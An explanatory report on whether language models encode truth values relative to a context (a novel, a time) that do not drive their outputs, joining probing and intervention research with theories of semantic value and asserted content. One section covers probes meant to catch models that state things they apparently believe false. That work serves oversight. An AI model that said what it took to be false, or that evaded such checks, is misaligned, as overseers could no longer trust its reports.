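# Whether language models encode context-relative truth values that do not drive their outputs

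## What does the question ask?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers from which researchers can recover information about the text, including, with varying success, whether a sentence in it is true. But truth is often relative to a context. A sentence can be true in a story and false in the actual world, or true given premises that nobody accepts. The question is whether language models encode context-relative truth values that do not affect their outputs. Similarly, many theories in the philosophy of language hold that a sentence's semantic value, which helps settle the truth of larger sentences, can differ from its asserted content, which is what a speaker commits to by uttering the sentence alone.

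### From text to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example that after "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next token. To write a longer answer, the model adds a token to the text, runs again on the result, and repeats.

Inside the model, each token starts out as a generic list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. A stack of layers then revises the list. The list for a token at a given layer is its activation at that layer. In the standard description, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, a layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect what "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then transforms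 each token's numbers separately. Both blocks add their results to what was already there:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention result + feed-forward result

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

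Elhage and colleagues observe that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless another layer deletes it. A value that the model computes at layer 10 may therefore still be present at layer 30 even if no layer uses it.

### One sentence, two truth values

Suppose a prompt begins "In the novel, London is the capital of France" and then asks what the capital of France is.

| | In the novel | In the actual world |
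|---|---|---|
| "London is the capital of France" | true | false |
| Correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" | London | Paris |

The question needs a rider, "in the novel" or "in the actual world", before it has a single correct answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* separates the two standards in the same way: that 2025 work notes that following a false text faithfully is acceptable when the task is to stick to the text, and unacceptable when the task is to get the facts right. (Machine-learning researchers call the text before the sentence at issue the "context". Semanticists use the same word for the speaker, time, place and world of an utterance. The line about the novel is context in the machine-learning sense.)

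Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, tested almost exactly this example. Their prompts contained the statement that the capital of France is London, an instruction either to listen to that statement or to ignore it, and the question. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, models from three families got both versions of a question right 85–95% of the time. The researchers reason that a model must at least retrieve Paris from what it learned in training, retrieve London from the prompt, and choose which of them to give.

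The results for the Llama model that the researchers studied most closely suggest, if anything, that the model does not hold both answers while it outputs one of them. The layers that take in the instruction come first, and the researchers hypothesize that a later layer then loads only the answer that the instruction favors. The unused answer may never appear at the point where the model produces its reply. Even if it did, it would be the name of a city rather than a truth value, and a model could copy "London" from the prompt without encoding anywhere that a sentence is true in the novel.

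### Reading a value and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To look for "true in the novel", researchers would write many prompts with a fictional premise, follow each with a sentence that is true or false in that fiction, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the property is decodable. The sentences have to vary truth in the story independently of truth in the world, or the probe may learn to detect truth in the world instead. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states that probing measures what information is available in an activation and leaves open whether the model makes causal use of it, a limit that applies even to a perfect probe.

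An intervention changes an activation while the model is running so that researchers can see the effect. Minder and colleagues copied activations from a run with the "ignore" instruction into a run with the "listen" instruction, and the preferred answer switched from London to Paris. They then narrowed the effect down to a single direction in the activations of one layer, which is one fixed weighted combination of the numbers. When they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction by hand, the fine-tuned model still got both answers right for 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% with the instruction in place. This direction encodes the choice between the prompt and stored knowledge. The experiment did not test whether the model also encodes the London sentence as true according to the prompt and false according to stored knowledge.

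### Four claims that are easy to run together

If the model answers "Paris" to the version of the prompt that asks about the actual world, someone might claim any of the following about the value "true in the novel" for the London sentence.

1. It is decodable: a probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The model uses it somewhere: changing it changes something that the model computes later.
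3. It drives the answer: changing it changes the answer, for instance from Paris to London.
4. The model asserts it: the answer itself expresses that the sentence is true in the novel.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that earlier researchers in their field were tempted to infer that a model uses whatever information can be decoded from it. Decodability and use can each occur without the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little information about the count.

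Evidence from language models needs more careful interpretation. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model output the wrong candidate. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still identified the right one with 74% accuracy, about 37 times chance, which the paper treats as evidence that the value was "present but not used". This is good evidence that the right value didn't decide the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model made no use of it, because the value may have raised the right answer's score without making it the highest.

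*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) is closer to this report's subject because it studies a model's choice between "True" and "False". The researchers split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many rarely active parts. They then compared the features a probe relied on with the features to which the model's choice was most sensitive. Removing features that appeared in both groups flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. So a probe can classify truth correctly partly by using features that have little effect on the model's answer.

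A model can also use a value without that value driving its answer. For example, it might reply "Paris, although the novel makes it London". Changing the value "true in the novel" could then remove the remark about the novel without changing the answer "Paris".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can do that. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that an asserter produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that the agents it interacts with be able to sanction it. On their view, some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) also concludes that language models cannot assert, but from the premise that they cannot learn or understand causal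 relations. The experiments on activations do not depend on who is right, because a model's "assertion" can mean its declarative output, the statement that its answer amounts to, including any qualification such as "in the novel".

The qualification may be unspoken. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) contrasts a speaker who asserts a sentence with a pupil who reads it aloud from a worksheet. Only the pupil can add "but I don't believe that" without absurdity. A model that writes "London is the capital of France" while continuing the novel is in roughly the pupil's position, but it makes a mistake if it gives the same sentence in reply to a geography question.

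### Intermediate values and idle values

A language model can use an intermediate value to compute its answer without expressing that value. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the activations of the middle layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on fifty prompts that call for an unstated step, and the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

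A truth value could play the same role. Suppose a model is asked whether London is the capital of France in the novel while Paris is the capital in the actual world. The correct answer is just "yes". The model may reach it by evaluating each half and combining the results. Then "true in the novel" is an intermediate value, and about as close to a semantic value as we could hope to find in a neural network. But the model may also reach "yes" by matching the question against the wording of the prompt. A probe could succeed in either case. Distinguishing them would require changing the model's value for one half and checking whether its answer to the whole question changes.

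An idle value is decodable but affects nothing later in the computation. The same study of Claude contains a near example. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or detect whether the passage switches language partway through. The name of the language was present in the activations at comparable rates for every task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the language the model reported, and changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected the switch.

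So this encoding of "Spanish" had almost no effect on the output during the continuation task. The model must also have encoded the language in some other form, since otherwise it could hardly have kept writing in Spanish. Whether information affects the output therefore depends on the particular encoding and the task. An encoding that has little effect on the answer to one question can determine the answer to another, and a model can encode the same information in two places during one run while only one of them affects the output.

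This splits the original question in two. An intermediate truth value affects the output through the values that the model computes from it. If "does not drive the output" means "has no effect on it", intermediate values are ruled out and only unused ones qualify. If it means "is not what the output expresses", intermediate values qualify too. They are the more interesting case, because theories of meaning have no place for a semantic value that contributes nothing.

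The two kinds also need different evidence. One well-controlled intervention that works is enough to show that a model uses a value on a given task. Showing that a value is idle takes several failed interventions, because any one of them may have failed by missing the form in which the model stores the value. Neither "spider" nor "Spanish" is a truth value, so these experiments bear only indirectly on whether models encode truth values relative to a story. They do make it plausible that such a value could be intermediate or idle.

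### Probes as a check on what models say

Practical interest in the question comes mostly from attempts to detect false statements. A developer can train a model to profess a belief, and a model's written reasoning need not be what produced its answer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, conclude that behavior alone cannot prove belief, so they also examine activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) proposes probes for "knowing falsehoods", which it defines as transcripts containing a statement that the model believes to be false. The paper acknowledges that belief is hard to define in general and adopts working criteria. One criterion is that the model performed well in training on texts where good performance required internalizing the statement as true.

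The result of such a check depends on which truth value the probe detects. If a user asks about the novel and the model answers "London", a probe for truth in the actual world will flag a correct answer. A probe for truth in the novel will accept that answer, but it will also accept it when the model presents the novel's geography as fact.

Sutradhar and Roger report a result roughly like this. They placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its middle layers. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly than they did with an empty prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on documents about thousands of invented facts, they appeared no more strongly for a false fact in the prompt than for a true one. The original model did not act as if the false facts were true, so for that comparison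 the researchers ran it on text that the fine-tuned model had written. Still, the original model seems to represent that a premise in its prompt is false in the actual world. The measurement alone cannot show whether that signal affects what the model does. If it has no effect, erasing it would remove it from the measurement without changing the model's behavior.

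## Why do theories of meaning use values that nobody asserts?

Someone who says "It will be raining" does not assert that it is raining. Yet the sentence seems to contain "It is raining", and whether it is true depends on whether "It is raining" is true at some later time. So a theory that explains when the speaker is right needs truth values for a sentence the speaker did not assert, at times other than the time of speaking. Between the late 1950s and 1980, the philosophers Michael Dummett, David Kaplan and David Lewis each gave such values a role in their theories, but they disagreed about how the values relate to what people assert.

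### Three times and one shower

Suppose there are only three times, and it rains at the second. The usual rule for "will" in tense logic is that "It will be that S" is true at a time if S is true at some later time.

| Time of evaluation | "It is raining" | "It will be raining" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | true | false |
| 3 | false | false |

At time 1, "It is raining" is false. To evaluate "It will be raining" at time 1, we check whether "It is raining" is true at time 2 or time 3. It is true at time 2, so "It will be raining" is true at time 1. "It will be raining" is false at time 2 because the only later time, time 3, is dry, and it is false at time 3 because there is no later time.

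Now suppose also that it never snows. At time 1, "It is snowing" and "It is raining" are both false, but "It will be snowing" is false and "It will be raining" is true. The truth value of the shorter sentence at time 1 therefore doesn't determine the truth value of the longer one. "It is raining" must contribute at least its whole column of values (false, true, false) to the longer sentence, although a speaker who says it at time 1 makes a claim about only the first entry.

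### Kaplan's two roles for a situation

In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan distinguishes a context of use from a circumstance of evaluation. A context is a possible occasion for uttering a sentence. A circumstance is a situation, actual or not, for which we ask whether what the speaker said is true. It usually includes a world and a time.

His example is "I do not exist". Nobody can say this truly, but what a speaker says with it would be true if that speaker had never been born. It would even be true in a circumstance with no speakers. If "I" meant "the speaker in the circumstance", what was said could never be true, and it would follow that the speaker's existence is necessary. So the context first settles whom "I" refers to, and then we check whether what was said is true in the circumstance. "Now" works the same way. In "It will soon be the case that all that is now beautiful is faded", "soon"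 means that we check what is faded at a later time, while "now" still refers to the time of the utterance.

This gives a sentence two kinds of meaning, which Kaplan represents as functions:

- character: from contexts to contents
- content: from circumstances to truth values

He takes the content to be what the speaker said. He also holds that operators, expressions such as "it will be that" and "it is possible that", act on contents. If the content of "I am writing" already included the time, evaluating it at another time would change nothing, and tense operators would be redundant. So on his view the content has to be neutral about time, with the odd result that what someone says can be true in the morning and false in the afternoon.

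Kaplan saw that this was unusual. In a footnote, he gives two candidates for the content of "I am writing", one that includes the hour and date at which he is writing and one that leaves the time out. He puts the word "proposition" in scare quotes for the second, because propositions are traditionally understood to have fixed truth values, but he goes on calling such contents propositions.

### Lewis separates the two jobs

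Lewis kept much of this machinery but rejected the assumption behind the odd result. In "Index, Context, and Content" (1980), he works with truth at a context and an index, where an index is a list of the features that operators can shift. Glanzberg and King go through his examples in *Binding, Compositionality, and Semantic Values*. "There have been dogs" shifts the time, "Somewhere the sun is shining" the place, "Aunts must be women" the world, and "Strictly speaking, France is not hexagonal" the standard of precision. An index for a language with all of these operators contains a time, a place, a world and a standard of precision.

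According to Stojnić's *On the Connection between Semantic Content and the Objects of Assertion*, Lewis argued against replacing indices with shifted contexts because changing one feature of a context seldom produces another context. In any context, the speaker is at the context's place and time, in its world. If only the place changes, the speaker is no longer there. This is why "I am here now" is true whenever someone utters it, while "Necessarily, I am here now" is false.

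Each context has its own index, made up of the time, place, standard and world of the utterance. Lewis's postscript to "General Semantics" describes truth at this original index as the notion that bears directly on truthful speech, and truth at indices in general as "an auxiliary notion". Truth at other indices matters because a sentence's truth at the original index may depend on the values of its parts at shifted indices. In the rain example, the original index for a speaker at time 1 contains time 1, so the value "true" at time 2 is auxiliary.

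To get what the speaker asserts, Lewis takes the sentence's truth at a context and an index, fills in everything except the world from the context, and collects the worlds at which the sentence is true. For "It is raining" at time 1, the result is the set of worlds in which it rains at time 1. This set is a traditional proposition and does not vary over time, while the semantic value still does, as "will" requires. Lewis remarks that identifying the two would be "a convenience, nothing more", and that it cannot be done.

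Stojnić points out that Lewis assumes, without separate argument, that people assert traditional propositions, whose truth varies only with the world. The usual argument is that if someone says "It is raining" on a wet 15 April, nobody can object on a dry 16 April that what she said yesterday is false. This seems right for weather reports, though Stojnić notes that other examples count against the assumption. Relativists accept asserted contents whose truth varies with more than the world.

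### Adding "now"

Compare "It is raining" with "It is raining now", and keep the speaker at time 1.

| Time of evaluation | "It is raining" | "It is raining now" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | true | false |
| 3 | false | false |

The second column never changes because "now" refers to time 1 at whatever time we evaluate the sentence. Someone who utters either sentence alone at time 1 claims that it is raining at time 1. That claim is false in this example, but the two sentences would have the same truth value in any other world too. They also have the same truth value when uttered at time 2 or time 3. Yet "It will be the case that it is raining" is true at time 1, while "It will be the case that it is raining now" is false.

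For a speaker at time 2, the results are reversed. "It is raining now" is true at all three times of evaluation, so it stays true under "will", but "It will be raining" is false because time 3 is dry.

Rabern (2012), in *Against the identification of assertoric content with compositional value*, uses the same pair with a past-tense operator to show that asserted content is not compositional. The principle of compositionality requires that the meaning of a complex expression be a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine:

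meaning of (A combined with B) = f(meaning of A, meaning of B)

Two sentences can have the same asserted content when they stand alone but contribute different things to a larger sentence. "It is raining" and "It is raining now" are an example, because adding "will" to each produces sentences with different meanings. If the meaning of a sentence were its asserted content, "will" would take the same input in both cases, and the resulting sentences would have to mean the same, since a function cannot give two results for the same input.

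Rabern finds the pattern well beyond tense. Some philosophers hold that a speaker asserts the same thing with "Licorice is tasty" as with "Licorice is tasty to me", but only the first sentence reports Jonathan's taste when it follows "According to Jonathan". Such cases depend on contested views about taste, so they are less persuasive than the one about rain.

Theorists could resolve this problem in several ways. They could weaken compositionality, or follow Kaplan and deny that the two rain sentences say the same thing. They could also deny that "It is raining" is a part of "It will be raining", or let a sentence's meaning depend on where it occurs. Rabern mostly doesn't rule these options out, but he prefers to stop identifying semantic value with asserted content. This lets a theorist keep both the traditional view of assertion and a strong form of compositionality.

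### The same trouble with "everything"

Rabern's most detailed case comes from Kaplan's own formal language, LD (the "logic of demonstratives"). LD has variables such as x and y. An assignment settles which object each variable stands for, much as pointing at someone settles whom "she" stands for. Kaplan holds that a variable contributes only that object to the content.

Suppose the only individuals are Ann, who is asleep, and Bob, who is awake. Let F mean "is asleep", and take an assignment on which x and y both stand for Ann. Then Fx and Fy have the same content, that Ann is asleep. Adding "for every x" to the front of each gives ∀xFx and ∀xFy. By the standard rule, ∀xFx is true on an assignment if Fx is true on every assignment that differs from it at most in what x stands for.

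| Object given to x (y still stands for Ann) | Fx | Fy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | true | true |
| Bob | false | true |

So ∀xFx is false, because Bob is awake. But ∀xFy is true, because changing x makes no difference to Fy. Although Fx and Fy had the same content, ∀xFx and ∀xFy differ in truth value. Rabern concludes that LD has a compositional semantics, but not one that operates on Kaplan's contents. The column for Fx plays the same role as the column for "It is raining", with assignments in place of times.

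Rabern rejects the reply that Kaplan's claim was only about free variables, those that no quantifier governs, and that x is bound in ∀xFx. He answers that LD has a single set of variables, which can occur free or bound, with no difference in meaning between the two uses. Redesigning the language to have two sets would concede that the original version fails. The result also makes Kaplan's approach less economical. He had accepted time-neutral contents so that what people say could also be what operators act on, but his own quantifiers need something else to act on.

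### Dummett's third truth value

Dummett had drawn a similar distinction without relying on shifts in times or assignments. Rabern (2017), in *A bridge from semantic value to content*, traces it to Dummett's 1959 paper "Truth", in which Dummett holds that the point of an assertion is to rule out possibilities. An assertion divides the possible states of affairs into only two classes, those it excludes and those it leaves open.

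When France has no king, "The king of France is bald" doesn't seem true, and neither does its negation, "The king of France is not bald". A theorist can handle this by giving both sentences an intermediate truth value, ½. By contrast, "There is a unique king of France and he is bald" is plainly false in the same situation, and its negation is true.

| | One king, bald | One king, not bald | No king |
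|---|---|---|---|
| "The king of France is bald" | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| "There is a unique king of France and he is bald" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation of the first | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Negation of the second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two sentences exclude the same possibilities, since both leave open only the case where there is one king and he is bald. For Dummett they therefore have the same assertoric content, which is what a hearer comes to believe by accepting the assertion. They differ in what he calls ingredient sense, the contribution a sentence makes to the content of larger sentences. The difference between ½ and 0 does not affect what anyone asserts with either sentence on its own. Dummett thinks we should draw finer distinctions among the ways of failing to be true only if we need them to explain complex sentences.

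He later applied the distinction to the weather. "It is raining here" and "It is raining where I am" give a hearer the same information. Adding "always" to each makes them differ, because the speaker may travel.

Dummett's ingredient sense corresponds fairly well to Lewis's semantic value, and his assertoric content to Lewis's asserted content. Lewis's semantic values have extra features because operators shift them, whereas Dummett's ingredient senses have an extra truth value because negation is sensitive to it. Two very different problems thus led to the same distinction, which is some evidence for it.

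### From truth in the theory to truth in use

A table of truth values at indices does not explain what speakers do. Dummett compares it to a description of a game in which the final positions are sorted into two classes, with no mention that players try to reach a position in one of them. Someone with only that description would not know what winning was. Similarly, the rain table does not specify which row matters to someone who speaks at time 1.

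The philosopher John MacFarlane supplied names for the two parts of the task, which Rabern adopts. Semantics proper assigns values to words and gives the rules for combining them. Postsemantics takes the resulting value for a whole sentence, together with a context, and derives what a speaker asserts and whether it is true. For "It is raining", spoken at time 1, the steps are:

1. Semantics proper gives a function from times and worlds to truth values.
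2. Postsemantics fills in time 1, which leaves a function from worlds to truth values. This is the asserted content.
3. Filling in the actual world as well leaves one truth value, here "false".

If the sentence contains variables, the second step also fills in the assignment. So a speaker who says "It is F" of a particular object asserts of that object that it is F.

Rabern states the general requirement as the principle that, in a given context, the semantic value of an expression determines its asserted content. Asserted content does not determine semantic value, because "It is raining" and "It is raining now" share an asserted content but differ in semantic value. The theory applies the context only after combining the values of a sentence's parts. The value of "It will be raining" depends on the values of "It is raining" at other times, and a theory that fixed the time of the shorter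 sentence too early would lose those values.

Context can also affect whether an utterance is true without changing its content. MacFarlane (2009), in *Nonindexical contextualism*, argues that both sides in debates about context had confused context-dependent truth with context-dependent content. For example, Kaplan's time-neutral content for "It is raining" is the same at all three times, but an utterance of the sentence is false at time 1 and true at time 2 because the context supplies the time at which to evaluate the content.

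### Could the two notions be one after all?

Michael Glanzberg and Jeffrey King defend what they call the classical picture, on which the semantic value of a sentence in a context is the proposition it expresses. They think this view should be the default because it is simpler. A theorist who separates semantic values from propositions must give a rule for getting from one to the other and say whether that rule belongs to semantics or pragmatics. In a 2012 paper, Rabern treats this as no extra work, since the semantic values determine the propositions. Glanzberg and King reply that theorists who agree on every semantic value can still derive different propositions from them, so they also have to choose a rule.

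Their case against Lewis is empirical and rests on King's earlier argument that tenses are not operators. On his analysis, "It will be raining" means roughly that there is a time t later than the present at which it rains. The sentence contains a variable for times and does not contain "It is raining" as a part. One piece of evidence is that "I didn't turn the stove off" normally concerns a particular past occasion, much as a pronoun picks out a particular person. Another is "Every fugitive is now in jail", which is naturally read as being about people who were fugitives earlier. The past time applies only to the noun "fugitive", which is hard to explain if tenses are operators on whole sentences.

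If King is right, the "now" pair no longer refutes the identification. But his analysis uses variables, so Rabern's argument about "every x" applies to it. Suppose "It rains at t" is false when t is time 1, true when t is time 2 and false when t is time 3. At time 1, the result of adding "there is a later time t" depends on the values for times 2 and 3.

Glanzberg and King reply that the embedded sentence can keep an ordinary value on each assignment if the rule that combines it with the quantifier varies the assignment. In the example with Ann and Bob, the rule turns "x is asleep" into a function from people to truth values, and "every" then applies to that function. They admit that this breaks the strict form of compositionality, since Fx and Fy can have the same value on an assignment and still give different results. They argue that the usual reasons for compositionality, such as our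 ability to understand new sentences, support only a weaker principle. They also say that a strict theory should be judged by the meanings the rule combines after adjusting them. They find Rabern's alternative unattractive because it makes even the meaning of a name a function from assignments to individuals.

This is a serious defense of the claim that sentences have only one kind of content, but it is a much weaker challenge to the existence of unasserted values. On their account, too, the truth of "Everyone is asleep" depends on the value of "x is asleep" when x is Bob. They disagree with Rabern about whether that value is part of the embedded sentence's meaning or arises when the rule applies.

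King also objected that separating the notions causes trouble for reports of belief. In "Sometimes, John believes Frege is happy", the word "sometimes" has to act on something that varies over time. John would then seem to believe something whose truth value changes, which a defender of traditional propositions must deny. Rabern shows that two ordinary rules avoid this problem. "Sometimes" shifts the time, and "believes" relates John to the proposition obtained by holding that shifted time fixed. The sentence is then true if, at some time, John believes that Frege is happy at that time.

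### Stojnić's demand

Una Stojnić accepts for the sake of argument that semantic values differ from what people assert, and asks what connects the two. If semantic values did not help determine what people assert, she writes, they would be "an idle wheel" in a theory of communication. Compositionality is supposed to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard. But it governs semantic values, so unless these are connected to what people assert, it would explain nothing about what speakers convey.

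Lewis can easily get from a sentence's semantic value to its asserted content, as Stojnić agrees, by filling in the time and place from the context. She argues against Jason Stanley, who extends the distinction between the two from tense to necessity. "The author of *Waverley* is Scott" and "The actual author of *Waverley* is Scott" seem to convey the same information. But adding "necessarily" makes the first false, since someone else might have written the book, while the second stays true. Stanley says that the two sentences have the same asserted content but different semantic values. If we fill in the actual world from the context, as Lewis fills in the time, only a truth value is left, and there would be just two things anyone could assert.

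Rabern's 2017 reply gives the semantic value more structure by making it depend on two worlds, one that we treat as actual and one at which we evaluate the sentence. Suppose Scott wrote *Waverley* in world A and Jane Austen wrote it in world B.

| World treated as actual | "The author is Scott", evaluated at A / at B | "The actual author is Scott", evaluated at A / at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | true / false | true / true |
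| B | true / false | false / false |

"Necessarily" depends on a whole row. When A is the actual world, the first sentence is false at B and the second is true at both worlds, so only the second is necessary. The asserted content depends on the "diagonal", where the same world plays both roles (A with A, then B with B). On the diagonal, both sentences are true at A and false at B, so they assert the same thing. This content is again part of the semantic value, and Rabern concludes that the link exists.

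Stojnić doubted that people assert the diagonal content. If Jason says "I am in New Jersey" and someone answers "That's false", the answer is about Jason, whereas the diagonal content is closer to the claim that whoever is speaking is in New Jersey. Likewise, if Jason says "I am here now", the diagonal content is true in every world, but "What Jason said is necessarily true" seems false. Rabern replies that a word like "that" can pick up various contents, including the whole semantic value. Stojnić anticipates this reply and asks why we then hear only one reading of "That's false".

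Rabern's table provides the derivation she demands. It doesn't settle whether the result should be called "asserted content", and he allows that the answer depends on what the notion is for. This doesn't affect the case of tense, where both accept Lewis's way of recovering the content.

### Why these values are not idle

All of these theories use values that nobody asserts because those values affect the truth values of other sentences. If it were dry at time 2 instead of wet, "It is raining" would still be false at time 1, so nothing would change for a speaker who utters it then. But "It will be raining" would be false at time 1 instead of true.

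The corresponding value in a language model would therefore be an intermediate step in a computation rather than an unused value. Lewis's and Dummett's arguments do not show that a model contains any such values, since it could correctly answer whether it will rain without ever evaluating "It is raining" at a later time. The "now" pair offers one way to test for them, because the two sentences assert the same thing but contribute differently to sentences with "will".

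## How are truth values read from a model's activations?

Researchers usually give a model one short statement at a time, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and record the activation at the last token, often the period. They use the last token because information flows only forward through the text, so no earlier token's activation can reflect the whole statement. They do this for a few hundred statements labeled true or false, then look for a rule that predicts the label from the activation.

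Researchers also have to choose which layer to read. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group. Each activation in that model consists of 4,096 numbers.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each of these numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability:

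probability of "true" = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until statements labeled true get probabilities near 1 and statements labeled false get probabilities near 0. The weights define a truth direction, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the higher the probability. When Bürger and colleagues trained logistic regression on five topics and tested it on a sixth, it classified 94.5% of the statements correctly on average.

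*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a control for the possibility that a classifier with thousands of weights could find such a rule in any activations. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, once using activations from Llama-3.1-8B as released and once using activations from a copy with random weights. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). All four probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized one. So the probes depend on something the model learned in training, and could not have predicted the labels from the words alone.

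### The difference of means

A simpler probe needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = mean of true activations − mean of false activations

The probability of "true" is then σ(θ · a). In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain how this method can find a direction that logistic regression misses. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first and falsehood subtracts 1 from it, while an unrelated feature of the text adds −1, 0 or 1 to both.

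| | Other feature −1 | Other feature 0 | Other feature +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| False statement | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction uses only the first number, which is the only one that truth affects, but it can't classify every statement correctly because one true statement and one false statement both have 0 there. Logistic regression finds the first number minus the second, which is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. This classifies every statement correctly, but it gives weight to a number that truth doesn't affect.

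The rule from logistic regression is better for sorting statements, while the difference of means is better for changing the truth value inside the model and nothing else. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected formula for sorting, σ(θ · Σ⁻¹a), where the matrix Σ records how the numbers vary together among statements with the same label. In the example (with a little noise added, so that Σ has an inverse), the correction leads back to the first number minus the second. They use it only on new statements of the same kind as the training set, because it assumes that the other feature behaves as it did in training. On Meta's Llama-2 models, they found that the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and had more effect on answers in interventions.

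### Probes that failed on "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that the early probes had a basic weakness in handling negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network rather than a single weighted sum, and applied it to a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. After training on six topics, the probe correctly classified 81–83% of statements about a seventh, scientific facts. When the statements were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, depending on the layer.

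The probe scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it was systematically wrong. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have classified each negated statement the same way as the original and scored under 20%. The actual probe's score fell between these two figures.

Marks and Tegmark's data suggest that the probe may have been tracking how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities, −0.63 for the negated versions, and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do very well on plain statements and misclassify most negated ones.

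Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the plain versions of the facts in the test. Accuracy rose only to 53–60%, which they considered surprisingly poor. But the training data had only 550 negated statements among more than 16,000 plain ones, so a probe could do well in training while mishandling "not".

### Two truth directions instead of one

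Marks and Tegmark saw the same problem in plots of the activations. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and aligned in layers after that.

Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions that are present together. They label each statement with a truth value τ (+1 for true, −1 for false) and a polarity p (+1 for affirmative, −1 for negated), and approximate its activation as

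a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for that set of statements. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way. The researchers estimated both by least squares, which means choosing the directions that make the total squared error of the approximation as small as possible, and they used equal numbers of statements from each set.

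| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The moon orbits around the Earth" | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| "The moon does not orbit around the Earth" | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| "The giant anteater is a fish" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| "The giant anteater is not a fish" | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and equally long, true and false negated statements all score 0 along it, and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, say 1.5 to t_G's 1, true negated statements score 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 and false ones score +1.25, so the probe labels them backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann had found this pattern, although in a different model and with a more flexible probe.

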